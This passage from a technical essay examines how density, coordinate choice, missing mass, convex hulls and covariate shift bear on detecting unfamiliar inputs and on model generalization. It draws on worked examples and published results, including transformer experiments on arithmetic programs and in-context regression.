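If $q$ is uniform over a large region that contains the familiar data, the ratio is high exactly where $p(x)$ is low. Thresholding the density therefore works best against foreign inputs that are spread evenly in the chosen coordinates. This interpretation goes back to Bishop's *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*.

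Foreign inputs that are uniform in the new coordinates $f(x)$ have a density proportional to $|\det J_f(x)|$ in the old ones. Choosing coordinates therefore means choosing the density of foreign inputs to compare the familiar data with. In the laboratory example, someone who uses the raw scale assumes that a foreign concentration is as likely to fall between 0 and 1 as between 50 and 51, while someone who uses the log scale assumes that it is as likely to fall between 0.01 and 0.1 as between 10 and 100.

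Each interval accepts fewer foreign samples than the other when foreign concentrations are uniform on its own scale. If the concentrations are uniform from 0 to 100, the raw-scale interval wrongly accepts 5.2% of them and the log-scale interval 7.0%. If their logarithms are uniform and the concentrations run from 0.01 to 100, the raw-scale interval accepts 57% and the log-scale interval 43%. Whether a concentration of 6 should count as foreign depends on what kinds of foreign samples the laboratory expects, and the familiar data contain no information about those.

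For images, the default comparison is a uniform distribution over pixel values, which produces random static. By the same reasoning, thresholding the density of the pixels is the ideal way to tell photographs from static. Hardly anyone needs to make that distinction, and researchers have since built more realistic comparison distributions for images.

If one states $q$ explicitly, the dependence on coordinates disappears, because a change of coordinates divides both $p$ and $q$ by the same Jacobian factor, which cancels in their ratio. Kasieczka and colleagues saw this in an experiment with two-dimensional data. Familiar points had mean 0 in each coordinate and foreign points had mean 1, both with standard deviation 1. A normalizing flow trained on familiar data detected the foreign points reasonably well. It failed when each coordinate $x$ was replaced by its percentile, and did worse than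 chance when $x$ was replaced by $\tanh(x + 2)$. That function squeezes high values together, so the familiar density becomes highest near $x = 2$, where foreign points are common. The researchers also trained a classifier to separate familiar data from a mixture containing 10% foreign points, which amounts to estimating a density ratio. The classifier performed equally well in all three sets of coordinates.

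Conversely, Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, recast the search for density level sets as a classification problem, with the data as one class and the reference measure as the other. If the reference measure is a probability distribution, drawing artificial points from it and looking at them makes it easier to see whether they resemble any foreign input that might occur.

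However, $q$ is usually unknown. appliedAI TransferLab describes the common workaround, which is to assume that anomalies are rare, overlap little with familiar data and are not too concentrated in space. These assumptions lead back to thresholding the density. But concentration depends on the coordinates, so the choice of coordinates still matters.

A wrong guess makes detection worse even in one dimension. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* considers familiar data with mean 0 and foreign data with mean 2, both Gaussian with standard deviation 1. The ratio of foreign to familiar density increases with $x$, so the best test flags only high values. Thresholding the familiar density flags both tails, although very low values are even rarer among foreign inputs. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random foreign input as more foreign than a random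 familiar one (0.5 is chance). The best test reaches an AUROC of 0.92 and the density test 0.86, even though the density model is perfect.

### Densities in learned features

Because densities depend on the coordinates, they may work better in coordinates that a neural network has learned. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) defend densities on this ground in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They prove that ranking inputs by the familiar density $p$ gives the best possible AUROC if foreign inputs are uniformly distributed. Uniformity isn't necessary, though, as long as the ratio $q/p$ of foreign to familiar density rises whenever $p$ falls. This also happens when both distributions are Gaussian with the same centre and the foreign one is wider.

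They trained a diffusion model, a generative model that learns to remove noise and can also be used to compute densities, on the internal features of an image classifier instead of on pixels. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and similar image collections as the foreign data, their two density scores reached AUROCs of 0.87 and 0.89, while the best existing method reached 0.91. With ImageNet-200, which has 200 kinds of object, the two scores reached only 0.52 and 0.59, compared with 0.84 for the best method.

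Järve and colleagues suspect that their diffusion model was too small for the 200 classes, which is plausible because a single Gaussian fitted to the same features scored 0.71. The foreign images may also have been far from uniform in those features, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* has evidence that a better density model doesn't always detect foreign images better. The paper fitted one Gaussian per class to the features of an ImageNet classifier, then gradually replaced the estimated covariance with the identity matrix. The fit to familiar images got worse, but the detection of foreign ones steadily improved.

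The choice of features can matter more than anything else. Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, trained the same kind of diffusion model on features from several networks. Two of these, MAE and DINO, had the same architecture and had learned from the same images without labels, but by different training methods. Across four foreign image collections, the average AUROC was 0.64 with MAE's features and 0.87 with DINO's. On one collection, photographs of plants and animals, MAE's features gave 0.41, which is worse than chance. Two detectors based on distances and on directions in feature space showed a similar gap, so the problem isn't specific to densities. (Such features also discard information, so they change more than the coordinates.)

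Järve and colleagues conjecture that one can always transform the space so that foreign inputs become uniformly distributed. This is true under mild conditions, because the percentile map that makes $p$ uniform can be constructed for $q$ instead. But constructing it requires knowing $q$, and anyone who knows $q$ can compute the density ratio directly.

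## How much of the distribution does a finite sample cover?

Level sets, typical sets and density ratios all require a known density, but developers have only a finite list of training examples. Under a continuous distribution, each individual value has probability zero, so a new draw differs from every training example with probability 1. If coverage requires an exact match, a training set of any finite size therefore covers none of the distribution. The question is useful only if a draw counts as covered when it lies within some distance $r$ of a training point.

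### Missing mass at radius r

The missing mass at radius $r$ is the probability that a new draw lies farther than $r$ from every training point. For $t$ training points $X_1, \dots, X_t$ and a distance $d$, it is

$$U_t(r) = P(\{x : d(x, X_i) > r \text{ for every } i\})$$

Berend and Kontorovich (2018), in *The Missing Mass Problem*, bound its average over all possible training sets. The bound uses the covering number $N(r)$, the smallest number of balls of radius $r$ that together contain the whole space:

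$$\mathbb{E}[U_t(2r)] \le \frac{N(r)}{e\,t}$$

To derive the bound, we divide the space into $N(r)$ cells, each inside one of the balls. A cell with probability $p$ contains no training point with probability $(1-p)^t$, so on average it adds at most $p(1-p)^t$ to the missing mass. This product is small when $p is large, because the cell probably contains a training point, and also when $p$ is small, because the cell holds little probability. It is largest at $p = 1/(t+1)$, where it is below $1/(et)$. Summing over the $N(r)$ cells gives the bound.

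Berend and Kontorovich state the result for radius $r$, but the argument only proves it for $2r$, because two points in the same ball can be $2r$ apart. Maurer (2022), in *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces*, uses an example for another purpose that also shows why this difference matters. On the surface of a sphere of radius 1 in very many dimensions, one ball of radius 1.2 around the centre contains the whole sphere, so $N(1.2) = 1$. But random points on the sphere are nearly all about 1.41 apart, so the missing mass at radius 1.2 is close to 1 unless the sample is enormous.

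As an example, consider the unit cube in $d$ dimensions, with distance measured by the largest difference in any one coordinate (the sup norm). A ball of radius 0.1 is a cube of side 0.2. Five of these fit along each axis, so $N(0.1) = 5^d$. Pushing the bound on the missing mass at radius 0.2 below 1% takes about $37 \times 5^d$ samples. That is about 920 in 2 dimensions, 360 million in 10 and 3.5 quadrillion in 20. For the 3,072 dimensions of a small colour photograph, it is about $10^{2149}$, even though a radius of 0.2 is generous. At that radius, two images count as neighbours if no brightness value differs by more than a fifth of the full range.

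These figures are upper bounds that hold for every distribution on the cube. The bound on the cells is nearly tight when one cell holds most of the probability and each of the others has a probability of about $1/t$. A uniform distribution needs fewer samples, because the probability that a given cell is empty is about $e^{-t/N}$, which drops below 1% at $t = 4.6N$, or 440 trillion samples in 20 dimensions.

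But with uniform data, the number of points needed still grows exponentially with the dimension $d$. Each training point covers at most a cube of side 0.4, with volume $0.4^d$, so covering 99% of the probability takes at least $0.99 \times 2.5^d$ points, or about 90 million in 20 dimensions.

### How low-dimensional data escape the bound

Only cells with nonzero probability count toward the bound. Suppose all the data lie on the diagonal of the cube, where every coordinate has the same value. Then five of the $5^d$ cells contain all the data, and 184 samples bring the bound below 1%, whether the cube has 2 dimensions or 3,072. More generally, the number of cells that a smooth surface of dimension $m$ passes through grows like $(1/r)^m$ as the radius $r$ shrinks, while the total number of cells grows like $(1/r)^d$.

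Noise makes little difference if it is small compared with the radius. Suppose a sensor adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.01 to each coordinate of a point on the diagonal, in 20 dimensions. The nominal support is now the whole space, and a finite sample covers almost none of it. But ten cubes of side 0.2, placed along the diagonal, still hold about 99.999% of the probability, so 368 samples bring the expected missing mass at radius 0.2 to about 1%.

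### Measuring coverage

Without assumptions about the distribution, no sample size guarantees good coverage. Berend and Kontorovich prove that the expected missing mass can fall towards zero arbitrarily slowly when there are infinitely many possible outcomes.

One can, however, estimate the missing mass from the sample itself. For discrete data, Alan Turing and I. J. Good estimated it as the share of the sample made up of values seen exactly once. Maurer extends their method to distances, using the share of training points that lie farther than $r$ from all the others. For $n$ training points, the root-mean-square error is at most $\sqrt{7/n}$ in any number of dimensions, or 1.2 percentage points for 50,000 points.

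Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, reports that the two closest training images in CIFAR-10 are 701 apart in Euclidean distance, with brightness measured from 0 to 255. This corresponds to a typical difference of about 13 brightness steps per value. At a radius of 700, each of the 50,000 training images is therefore isolated, and the estimated missing mass is 100%. A radius of 4,838, the average distance between two training images, would cover far more, but it would often count unrelated photographs as neighbours.

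The missing mass is also the false-alarm rate of a detector that flags any input farther than $r$ from every training point. If $r$ is chosen so that the missing mass is 5%, the region within $r$ of the training points is an effective support at the 95% level, defined by distance instead of density.

The estimate applies only to the sample in hand, because two samples that differ in a single point can have very different coverage. In Maurer's full example, points are drawn from a sphere, except for a small probability of drawing its centre, which is at distance 1 from every other point. If the training sample includes the centre, the missing mass at radius 1.2 drops from nearly 1 to 0.

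### The union of balls as an estimate of the support

The covered region, a union of balls around the training points, is also a classic estimate of the support itself. Devroye and Wise proposed it in 1980:

$$\hat S_n = \bigcup_{i=1}^n B(X_i, \varepsilon_n)$$

Here $B(X_i, \varepsilon_n)$ is the ball of radius $\varepsilon_n$ around the training point $X_i$. The radius must shrink as the sample grows. With a fixed radius, the estimate would keep extending past the true edge by up to that radius, however many points one collected. But if the radius shrinks too fast, gaps open between the balls. Cholaquidis, Moreno and Pateiro-López (2023), in *On standardness*, give a lower limit:

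$$\varepsilon_n > \left(\frac{2 \log n}{n\,\delta\,\omega_d}\right)^{1/d}$$

The constant $\omega_d$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1. The constant $\delta$ is a lower bound on density, meaning that every small ball centred in the support must have a probability of at least $\delta$ times its volume. For a uniform distribution on the unit square, the ratio of probability to volume is lowest at the corners, where only a quarter of the ball lies inside the square, so $\delta = 1/4$. The radius must then exceed 0.13 for 1,000 points and 0.006 for a million. For the 10-dimensional unit cube, $\delta$ is 1/1024, and a million points still require a radius above 0.64, which is more than the distance of 0.5 from the centre of the cube to a face.

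The error also shrinks slowly. Error here means the Hausdorff distance between the support and its estimate, which is the farthest that any point of either set lies from the other. Vu, Bachoc and Pauwels (2019) collect the known rates in *Rate of convergence for geometric inference based on the empirical Christoffel function*. If the density stays above some positive minimum right up to the edge of the support, the error is of order $(\log n/n)^{1/d}$. Ignoring the logarithm, halving the error takes $2^d$ times as much data, or about 1,000 times as much in 10 dimensions.

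### Why thin tails are the hard part

The rate gets worse if the density falls to zero towards the edge, because few draws land there. Under a uniform distribution on [0, 1], one draw in 100 lands between 0 and 0.01 on average. If the density is $2x$ instead, only one in 10,000 does.

Suppose the density falls to zero like the distance from the edge raised to the power $a$. According to Vu and colleagues, the volume that the union of balls wrongly includes or leaves out can shrink at a rate close to $n^{-1/(d+a)}$ for $a = 1$ and $a = 2$. At that rate, halving the error in 2 dimensions takes about 8 times as much data when $a = 1$ and 16 times as much when $a = 2$.

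In *Adaptation to lowest density regions with application to support recovery*, Patschkowski and Rohde (2016) show that a density estimate can have a smaller absolute error where the density is low, even though fewer observations fall there. A bounded support can therefore be easier to recover than a density level set.

But Cholaquidis and colleagues prove that no finite sample can establish whether any positive $\delta$ exists, so nobody can check from the data whether the edge is thin. For example, a needle-shaped spike with a probability of $10^{-12}$, attached to an otherwise well-behaved support, would violate the condition, but practically no sample would contain a point from it.

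The method cannot recover the support of a distribution with unbounded tails. A Gaussian's support is the whole line, and any finite union of balls is bounded, so the Hausdorff distance between them is infinite at every sample size. The balls instead approximate an effective support that keeps growing with $n$. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard Gaussian is typically about 3.2, the largest of a million about 4.9 and the largest of a billion about 6.1.

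Keeping only the training points in dense regions gives the method a fixed target. *DBSCAN* (Wang, Lu and Rinaldo, 2017) studies a popular clustering algorithm that does this by keeping points with at least $k$ training points within a distance $h$. If a ball of radius $h$ has volume $V$, then $k/(nV)$ estimates the density, so the balls around the remaining points estimate the level set with that threshold, which deliberately excludes the thin tails.

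### The convex hull as a boundary

The convex hull of the training set gives a boundary without a choice of radius. It is the set of all weighted averages of training points, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1. In one dimension it is the interval from the smallest training value to the largest, and in two it is the region inside a rubber band stretched around the points. If the support is known to be convex, the hull is its maximum-likelihood estimate, and *The wrapping hull and a unified framework for volume estimation* (2017) notes that this estimate achieves the best possible rate of convergence.

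Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, say that a model interpolates when a new input falls inside the hull and extrapolates when it falls outside. In one dimension, nearly all predictions are interpolation. A new draw is equally likely to take any rank among the $n+1$ values, so it falls outside the range of the training data with probability $2/(n+1)$, or 0.2% for 1,000 training points.

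In many dimensions the reverse is true. For points drawn uniformly from a ball, the probability that a new point falls inside the hull goes to zero as $d$ grows if the sample stays smaller than $2^{d/2}/d$, which is about 11 trillion points at $d = 100$. According to *Random Volumes in d-dimensional Polytopes* (2020), Pivovarov proved that filling a ball takes a number of points that grows faster than exponentially. The other half of the theorem as Balestriero and colleagues state it, that the probability goes to 1 for larger samples, therefore cannot be right. For a cube, *Threshold for the expected measure of random polytopes* (2022) gives a threshold of about $2.14^d$ points, or roughly $10^{33}$ at $d = 100$.

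Balestriero and colleagues then tested which kind of dimension matters. They drew Gaussian data in a growing number of dimensions, data from a one-dimensional curve that winds through all of them, and Gaussian data confined to a flat four-dimensional subspace. Keeping the same share of new points inside the hull required exponentially more samples in the first two cases but not in the third. What counts is the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains the data. So a low intrinsic dimension helps with missing mass but not with the hull, unless the data are also flat. (Data in a flat four-dimensional subspace of a 1,000-dimensional space are also an exception to the paper's claim that interpolation almost never happens in any dataset with more than 100 dimensions.)

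Whether a new point falls inside the convex hull of the training data depends on the coordinates, as density does. Suppose we draw 1,000 training points at random from a circle of radius 1. Their hull is a polygon with its corners on the circle, so every new point on the circle falls outside it, though on average only about 0.00002 away. If we record the same points by angle and radius instead, they lie on a straight segment, and 99.8% of new points fall inside the hull.

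Real images behave like the curved data. Balestriero and colleagues cut central patches of increasing size from MNIST, CIFAR and ImageNet images, and also shrank whole images to the same numbers of pixel values. In both cases the share of test images inside the hull fell roughly exponentially as the number of dimensions grew, and it was negligible well before the full image size.

Learned features did not change this. The researchers passed images through a network trained on ImageNet and picked some of its 512 features at random. With 10 features, 92% of CIFAR test images fell inside the hull of the training images. That share fell to 21% with 20 features and 0% with 30. For ImageNet, with a million training images, the corresponding shares were 90%, 26% and 1%.

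### How far outside the hull are test images?

Yousefzadeh found that all test images in MNIST and CIFAR-10 lie outside the convex hull of their training sets. In CIFAR-10, the farthest test image is about 3,500 from the hull, roughly a quarter of the hull's diameter of 13,621. Random points would be much farther away.

Test images are therefore fairly near the hull, but the gap is too large to dismiss as noise. For the farthest image, it corresponds to a typical difference of about 63 brightness steps per value. When Yousefzadeh moved test images to the nearest point of the hull, the object in the picture changed, not just the background. The nearest point was typically a blend of a few training images (26 in one case) and was considerably closer to the test image than any single training image was.

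Whether test samples fall inside the hull in feature space depends mainly on how many dimensions one keeps. Yousefzadeh found all CIFAR-10 test images outside the hull even in the 64 features just before a network's final layer. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, found most test samples inside the hull in a lower-dimensional representation of the last hidden layer. These results differ but are compatible, since Balestriero and colleagues saw the share inside fall from 92% to 0% as the number of features rose from 10 to 30.

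### What hull membership says about generalization

The experiments rule out the explanation that image classifiers work only by interpolating between training images in pixel space. *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models* (2021) stresses that whatever a model does outside the hull of its training set is extrapolation by definition. But the definition sets no minimum distance, so it doesn't distinguish a point 0.00002 outside a polygon from a completely unfamiliar input.

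Hull membership also cannot explain which test images a classifier gets wrong if all of them are outside the hull, since the images it gets right are outside too. When every pixel is either black or white, any image that is not in the training set is outside the hull, even if it differs from a training image in only one pixel. With 0 for black and 1 for white, each image is a corner of a cube, and no corner is an average of other corners.

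Being inside the convex hull doesn't mean an input resembles the training data either. If the training data form two tight clusters around −5 and 5, the value 0 is inside the hull although almost no data lie near it. The average of all CIFAR-10 training images is also inside their hull, but it is a blur that resembles none of them.

Distance to the hull can be informative even when hull membership is not. Yousefzadeh cites an earlier experiment that reduced MNIST images to 100 dimensions and computed the distance from each test image to a separate hull for each digit. Those distances were enough to predict the correct digit for more than 98.5% of the test images. Bonnasse-Gahot also found that measures of proximity to the training set track accuracy better than hull membership does. These results don't establish how well distance predicts errors in general.

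## Does a model fail where the support ends, or where training data are thin?

A model can fail on new inputs even when the training and test distributions have the same support. Suppose the training inputs follow a standard Gaussian, N(0, 1), and the test inputs follow N(3, 1). Both have the whole real line as their support. But half the test inputs lie above 3, where a training set of 10,000 points would have only about 13 or 14.

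In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the right answer for each input stays the same. This is the simplest setting for the question, because every new error must come from where the inputs lie.

### How much is a training point worth?

The classic correction for covariate shift is importance weighting. Each training point gets a weight equal to the density ratio, the test density $q$ divided by the training density $p$. For the two Gaussians this is

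$$w(x) = \frac{q(x)}{p(x)} = e^{3x - 4.5}$$

A weighted average of the loss over training points then estimates the average loss over test points, because $\mathbb{E}_P[w(X)\,\ell(X)] = \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(X)]$ for any loss $\ell$. The weight is 0.011 for a training point at 0 and 90 for one at 3.

The estimate is right on average but very noisy, because a few points carry most of the weight. If the losses have independent noise of equal variance, then $n$ weighted training points are worth about $n / \mathbb{E}_P[w^2]$ test points. Since $\mathbb{E}[e^{tX}] = e^{t^2/2}$ for a standard Gaussian,

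$$\mathbb{E}_P[w^2] = \mathbb{E}_P[e^{6X - 9}] = e^{18 - 9} = e^9 \approx 8{,}100$$

So 10,000 training points are worth about one test point.

Estimating the same quantity from the weights of 10,000 draws typically gives a few dozen, which is too high. The second moment of the weights comes mostly from values near 6, and a standard Gaussian exceeds 6 only once in a billion draws.

In high dimensions, even a small shift in each coordinate has this effect. For Gaussians with standard deviation 1 in every coordinate, the second moment is $e^{\|s\|^2}$, where $\|s\|$ is the distance between their centres. Moving each of 1,000 coordinates by a tenth of a standard deviation gives $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

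The loss is limited if the density ratio never exceeds some number $b$. Pathak, Ma and Wainwright (2022) show in *A new similarity measure for covariate shift with applications to nonparametric regression* that, under this bound and for a smooth but otherwise unknown target function, $n$ training points give the same error guarantee as $n/b$ points from the test distribution, up to a constant. *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression* (2022) proves that kernel ridge regression, which fits a smooth function by penalising roughness, has the best possible error rate under bounded ratios with a carefully chosen penalty, up to a logarithmic factor.

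A bounded ratio can still be useless in practice. If we take any training distribution on the unit interval and replace one draw in a trillion with a draw from the test distribution, the training support contains the whole test support and the ratio is at most $10^{12}$. The $n/b$ rule then requires a trillion training points to match the guarantee from a single test point.

### Counting neighbours within a radius

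The figure of one test point is too pessimistic for a smooth function, because a training point at 2.9 says a lot about the right answer at 3. Pathak and colleagues therefore measure overlap at a chosen radius $h$. If $B(x,h)$ is the ball of radius $h$ around $x$, their measure is

$$\rho_h(P, Q) = \int \frac{1}{P(B(x,h))}\,dQ(x)$$

With $n$ training points, the expected number within $h$ of $x$ is $n\,P(B(x,h))$, and $\rho_h/n$ is the average of its reciprocal over test inputs. This average is also an upper bound on the missing mass at radius $h$ when new draws come from the test distribution.

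They use this measure to bound the error of a simple method, which predicts the average label of all training points within $h$. Suppose the true function $f$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, and the labels have noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Then the mean squared error on test inputs is at most a constant times

$$L^2 h^2 + \frac{\max|f|^2 + \sigma^2}{n}\,\rho_h(P,Q)$$

As $h$ grows, the first term increases because distant neighbours have different correct outputs, and the second decreases because a wider ball contains more neighbours to average over.

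As $n$ grows, the second term shrinks and the best radius $h$ gets smaller. With uniform data on the unit cube in $k$ dimensions and no shift, $\rho_h$ grows like $h^{-k}$ and the best $h$ is proportional to $n^{-1/(k+2)}$. Multiplying $n$ by 1,000 therefore divides the best $h$ by 10 in one dimension, but by only about 1.8 in ten dimensions.

The radius $h$ that matters therefore depends on how much data there is and how smooth the function is. In the limit of unlimited data, the radius goes to zero, and the measure stays finite only if nearly every test input has positive training probability in every ball around it, which means that the input lies in the nominal support. So for this method the nominal support matters in the limit, but at any actual sample size the training probability within $h$ of the test inputs matters instead.

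Thin data can slow learning a lot even when the support doesn't change. Suppose that on [0, 1] the test inputs are uniform and the training density is $5x^4$. A tenth of the test inputs fall below 0.1, but only one training point in 100,000 does. Pathak and colleagues' calculation then gives an error that falls like $n^{-1/3}$, compared with $n^{-2/3}$ without the shift, so halving the error takes 8 times as much data instead of 2.8 times. They also prove a matching lower bound on the unit interval, so no method can guarantee a faster rate for every pair of distributions whose $\rho_h$ grows at a given speed.

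For the two Gaussians, the measure gives quite different results from the importance weights. With 10,000 training points, a test input at 3 has about 60 training points within 0.5 and about 9 within 0.1, which is plenty for a slowly varying function. But 11% of test inputs have fewer than one expected training point within 0.5, and 25% have fewer than one within 0.1. Reducing the 11% to 1% would take about 1.5 million training points.

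Despite this, $\rho_h$ is infinite for these Gaussians at every radius up to 3. Far out in the tail, the training probability falls so much faster than the test density that a few extremely rare test inputs dominate the average. The bound then gives no information, although most test inputs have neighbours. Zamolodtchikov (2026), in *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift*, identifies unbounded inputs as the weak point of such measures and replaces the ball with a power of the training density:

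$$\mathcal{T}(\gamma) = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim Q}\big[p(X)^{-\gamma}\big]$$

This average typically becomes infinite once $\gamma$ passes a critical value $\gamma^*$, which is lower when test inputs land more often where training data are thin. For functions of one variable with bounded slope, the error falls like $n^{-\gamma^*}$ if $\gamma^*$ is below 2/3, and like $n^{-2/3}$ otherwise, ignoring logarithmic factors. The method behind this result uses a larger radius to find neighbours where training points are sparse, instead of the same radius everywhere.

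For example, let the training inputs follow an exponential distribution with mean 1 and the test inputs one with mean $m$, so that both supports are the nonnegative numbers. Then $\gamma^* = 1/m$. A test mean below 1.5 leaves the rate unchanged, while a test mean of 3 gives a rate of $n^{-1/3}$. The threshold at 1.5 is unrelated to the support, which is the same for every $m$.

Zamolodtchikov's conditions exclude Gaussians because their tails are too light. *Nearest-Neighbour Matching on Unbounded Supports and Covariate Shift Transfer* (2026) uses conditions on the density ratio that cover Gaussians, and allows test distributions with heavier tails than the training distribution.

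### Seven million programs

These theorems concern methods that average over neighbours, and a neural network might behave differently. In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026) tested transformers on a problem small enough that they could list every case. They enumerated arithmetic programs with one input $x$ and at most six operations, such as addition, division, sine and square root. About 7 million programs remained after they removed duplicates and programs that rarely gave valid outputs. The model is given 1,000 input–output pairs from a hidden program and must write a program that matches all of them.

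The researchers measured the distance between two programs by giving each program two sets of 32 coordinates. The semantic coordinates summarise the shape of the program's graph, and the syntactic ones summarise which fragments its expression tree contains. The expressions $x + x$ and $x + x + x$ have the same graph after rescaling, so they have the same semantic coordinates but different syntactic ones.

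The first experiment varied how often different kinds of program appeared but kept the range of programs the same. One training set of a million programs was spread evenly over the semantic coordinates and another over the syntactic ones. A third, which they call diverse, was spread evenly over groups of programs that compute the same function. They tested each model on held-out programs sampled in each of the three ways. The table gives the share solved at the first attempt.

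| Training set | Semantic test | Syntactic test | Diverse test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | 30.5% | 10.6% | 9.9% |
| Syntactic | 13.2% | 18.4% | 15.5% |
| Diverse | 18.9% | 19.5% | 19.3% |

The semantically trained model loses about two thirds of its accuracy when only the density changes. The model with diverse training solves about 19% of each of the three test sets, so differences in difficulty don't explain the drop. Ten attempts per problem raise all the scores, but the semantically trained model still scores much higher on the semantic test (54.9%) than on the other two (about 30%).

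The second experiment was meant to test models outside the support of the training data. The researchers found the centre of all programs in one set of coordinates and drew a sphere around it that contained 80% of them. They trained on programs inside the sphere and tested on other programs either inside or outside it. In semantic coordinates, the share solved was 13.1% both inside and outside the sphere. In syntactic coordinates, it fell from 18.8% inside to 13.0% outside, a relative loss of about 30%. So leaving what they call the support reduced the share solved by at most half as much, in relative terms, as the change of density in the first experiment.

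Voigt and colleagues' "support" is an effective support, defined by an 80% probability level, a chosen set of coordinates and distance from a single centre. It differs from the nominal support in both experiments. They divided the programs into training and test pools, so every test program had zero probability of appearing in training, even in the experiment with "constant support". A program just outside the sphere can also be very close to training programs just inside it. The semantic result could mean that the model extrapolates well to new behaviour, as they conclude, or that this sphere doesn't separate familiar problems from unfamiliar ones.

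Distance to the nearest training program gives a more direct comparison. When the test distribution differed from the training distribution, the problems the models solved were on average closer to the training set than those they failed. On the diverse test set, which the training data covered evenly, solved and failed problems were about equally close. These results suggest, but don't prove, that success depends on nearby examples, because longer programs may be both harder and farther from other programs.

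Larger models did better everywhere, with accuracy rising in proportion to the logarithm of computing power, but the syntactic gap widened. The largest model had only eight layers and wrote its answer without intermediate reasoning, so the experiment is better evidence about how density and distance affect a model than about what current coding systems can do.

### When the edge of the training range matters

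A uniform training distribution makes the edge of the support easier to study, because its density is constant up to the edge and zero beyond it. In *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, Naim, Bolte and Asher (2026) trained transformers to predict a polynomial's value at a new $x$ from a list of its points, which for a straight line are pairs $(x, ax + b)$. During training, $x$, $a$ and $b$ were all uniform between −1 and 1. At test time, the range of $x$ was the same, but $a$ and $b$ were uniform between $-\sigma$ and $\sigma$.

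Some of the increase in error is only a matter of scale, since larger coefficients give larger values to predict. The average squared target for straight lines is $4\sigma^2/9$, so one can express the error as a share of that:

| $\sigma$ | Mean squared error | Share of average squared target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000009 | 0.002% |
| 2 | 0.04 | 2% |
| 3 | 0.62 | 16% |
| 5 | 4.29 | 39% |
| 10 | 27.06 | 61% |

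The model therefore does fail outside the training range, but not abruptly at the edge. With $\sigma = 2$, three quarters of the test lines have a coefficient outside that range, and the relative error is still only 2%. The error grows much larger for lines farther outside the range.

Leaving the support does not in itself make the problem harder. The labels have no noise, so two points determine a line, and ordinary least squares is exact at every $\sigma$. Kernel ridge regression with a polynomial kernel has a relative error of about 0.005% throughout. With both methods, multiplying all the labels by 10 multiplies the prediction by 10, which is not true of the transformer.

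Naim and colleagues found one cause in the final normalization layer, which puts a fixed limit on the model's output size. But a model trained without that layer did no better, with an error of 35.98 at $\sigma = 10$. They also found that attention, which combines information from the examples, concentrated on very few of them when the new $x$ was far outside the training range. Widening the training support and rescaling the labels in each prompt changed the size of the errors but didn't remove the pattern. If $\sigma$ were known, dividing every label by it would recover the training task exactly, so the information needed for a good prediction is available.

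A model's error can also fall outside the range of its training inputs. *Out-of-Support Generalisation via Weight-Space Sequence Modelling* tested a standard neural network beyond that range on two problems. On a cosine wave with a slight upward trend, the mean squared error rose from 0.0002 inside the range to 2.37 outside it. On air-quality data, where the network predicted one chemical sensor's reading from another's, the error fell from 0.32 to 0.23. Four quite different methods all had errors between 0.32 and 0.35 inside the range, so most of that error probably comes from noise, and there may be less noise at high readings.

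### Assumptions that replace data

If the true function is a straight line, even the shift from N(0, 1) to N(3, 1) is fairly harmless. With $n$ training points and noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the squared error of a least-squares line at $x$ is about $(1 + x^2)\sigma^2/n$. Averaged over the test inputs, this is $11\sigma^2/n$, compared with $2\sigma^2/n$ for a line fitted to $n$ points from the test distribution. So 10,000 training points are as useful as about 1,800 test points, whereas with importance weighting they were as useful as about one. The two calculations use the same distributions and differ only in what they assume about the function.

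A weaker assumption can be enough, even when every test input is outside the training support. *Into the Danger Zone* (Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang, 2026) proves this for holomorphic functions, which are smooth enough that their values on any small interval determine them everywhere they are defined. In one dimension, how far a polynomial fit can extrapolate depends on how far the function stays smooth when $x$ takes complex values.

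The function $f(x) = 1/(1 + x^2)$ is smooth on the real line but becomes infinite at the imaginary numbers $i$ and $-i$. Polynomial approximations fitted on training inputs between −1 and 1 therefore converge to $f$ only for $x$ between $-\sqrt{2}$ and $\sqrt{2}$, or about ±1.41. Within the training interval, each extra degree multiplies the error by about 0.41. At $x = 1.2$, outside it, the factor is about 0.77, so the approximation still improves, but more slowly.

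Noise makes this harder because the worst-case ratio of the error at 1.2 to the error inside the interval grows exponentially with the degree of the polynomial. Under the bound that Adcock and colleagues cite, the ratio is about 5,000 for degree 10 and 5 million for degree 20. Using lower degrees limits the ratio, but the error then falls only as a power of the sample size.

For functions of very many variables, the error usually falls as a power of the sample size even inside the training range, so stable extrapolation loses less accuracy by comparison. If the function depends more and more smoothly on the later variables, Adcock and colleagues obtain the same power on a box larger than the training box by a constant factor. The guarantee covers every test distribution inside that box, even those that don't overlap with the training data, and it doesn't require a density ratio. General-purpose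 bounds add a penalty for the distance between the training and test distributions, and collecting more data doesn't shrink that penalty.

The result depends on the strong assumption that the target function is holomorphic. Many solutions of physical equations are, but there is no evidence that the correct label of a photograph varies this smoothly with its pixels. The proof also uses networks built to imitate polynomials, which differ from the networks people normally train.

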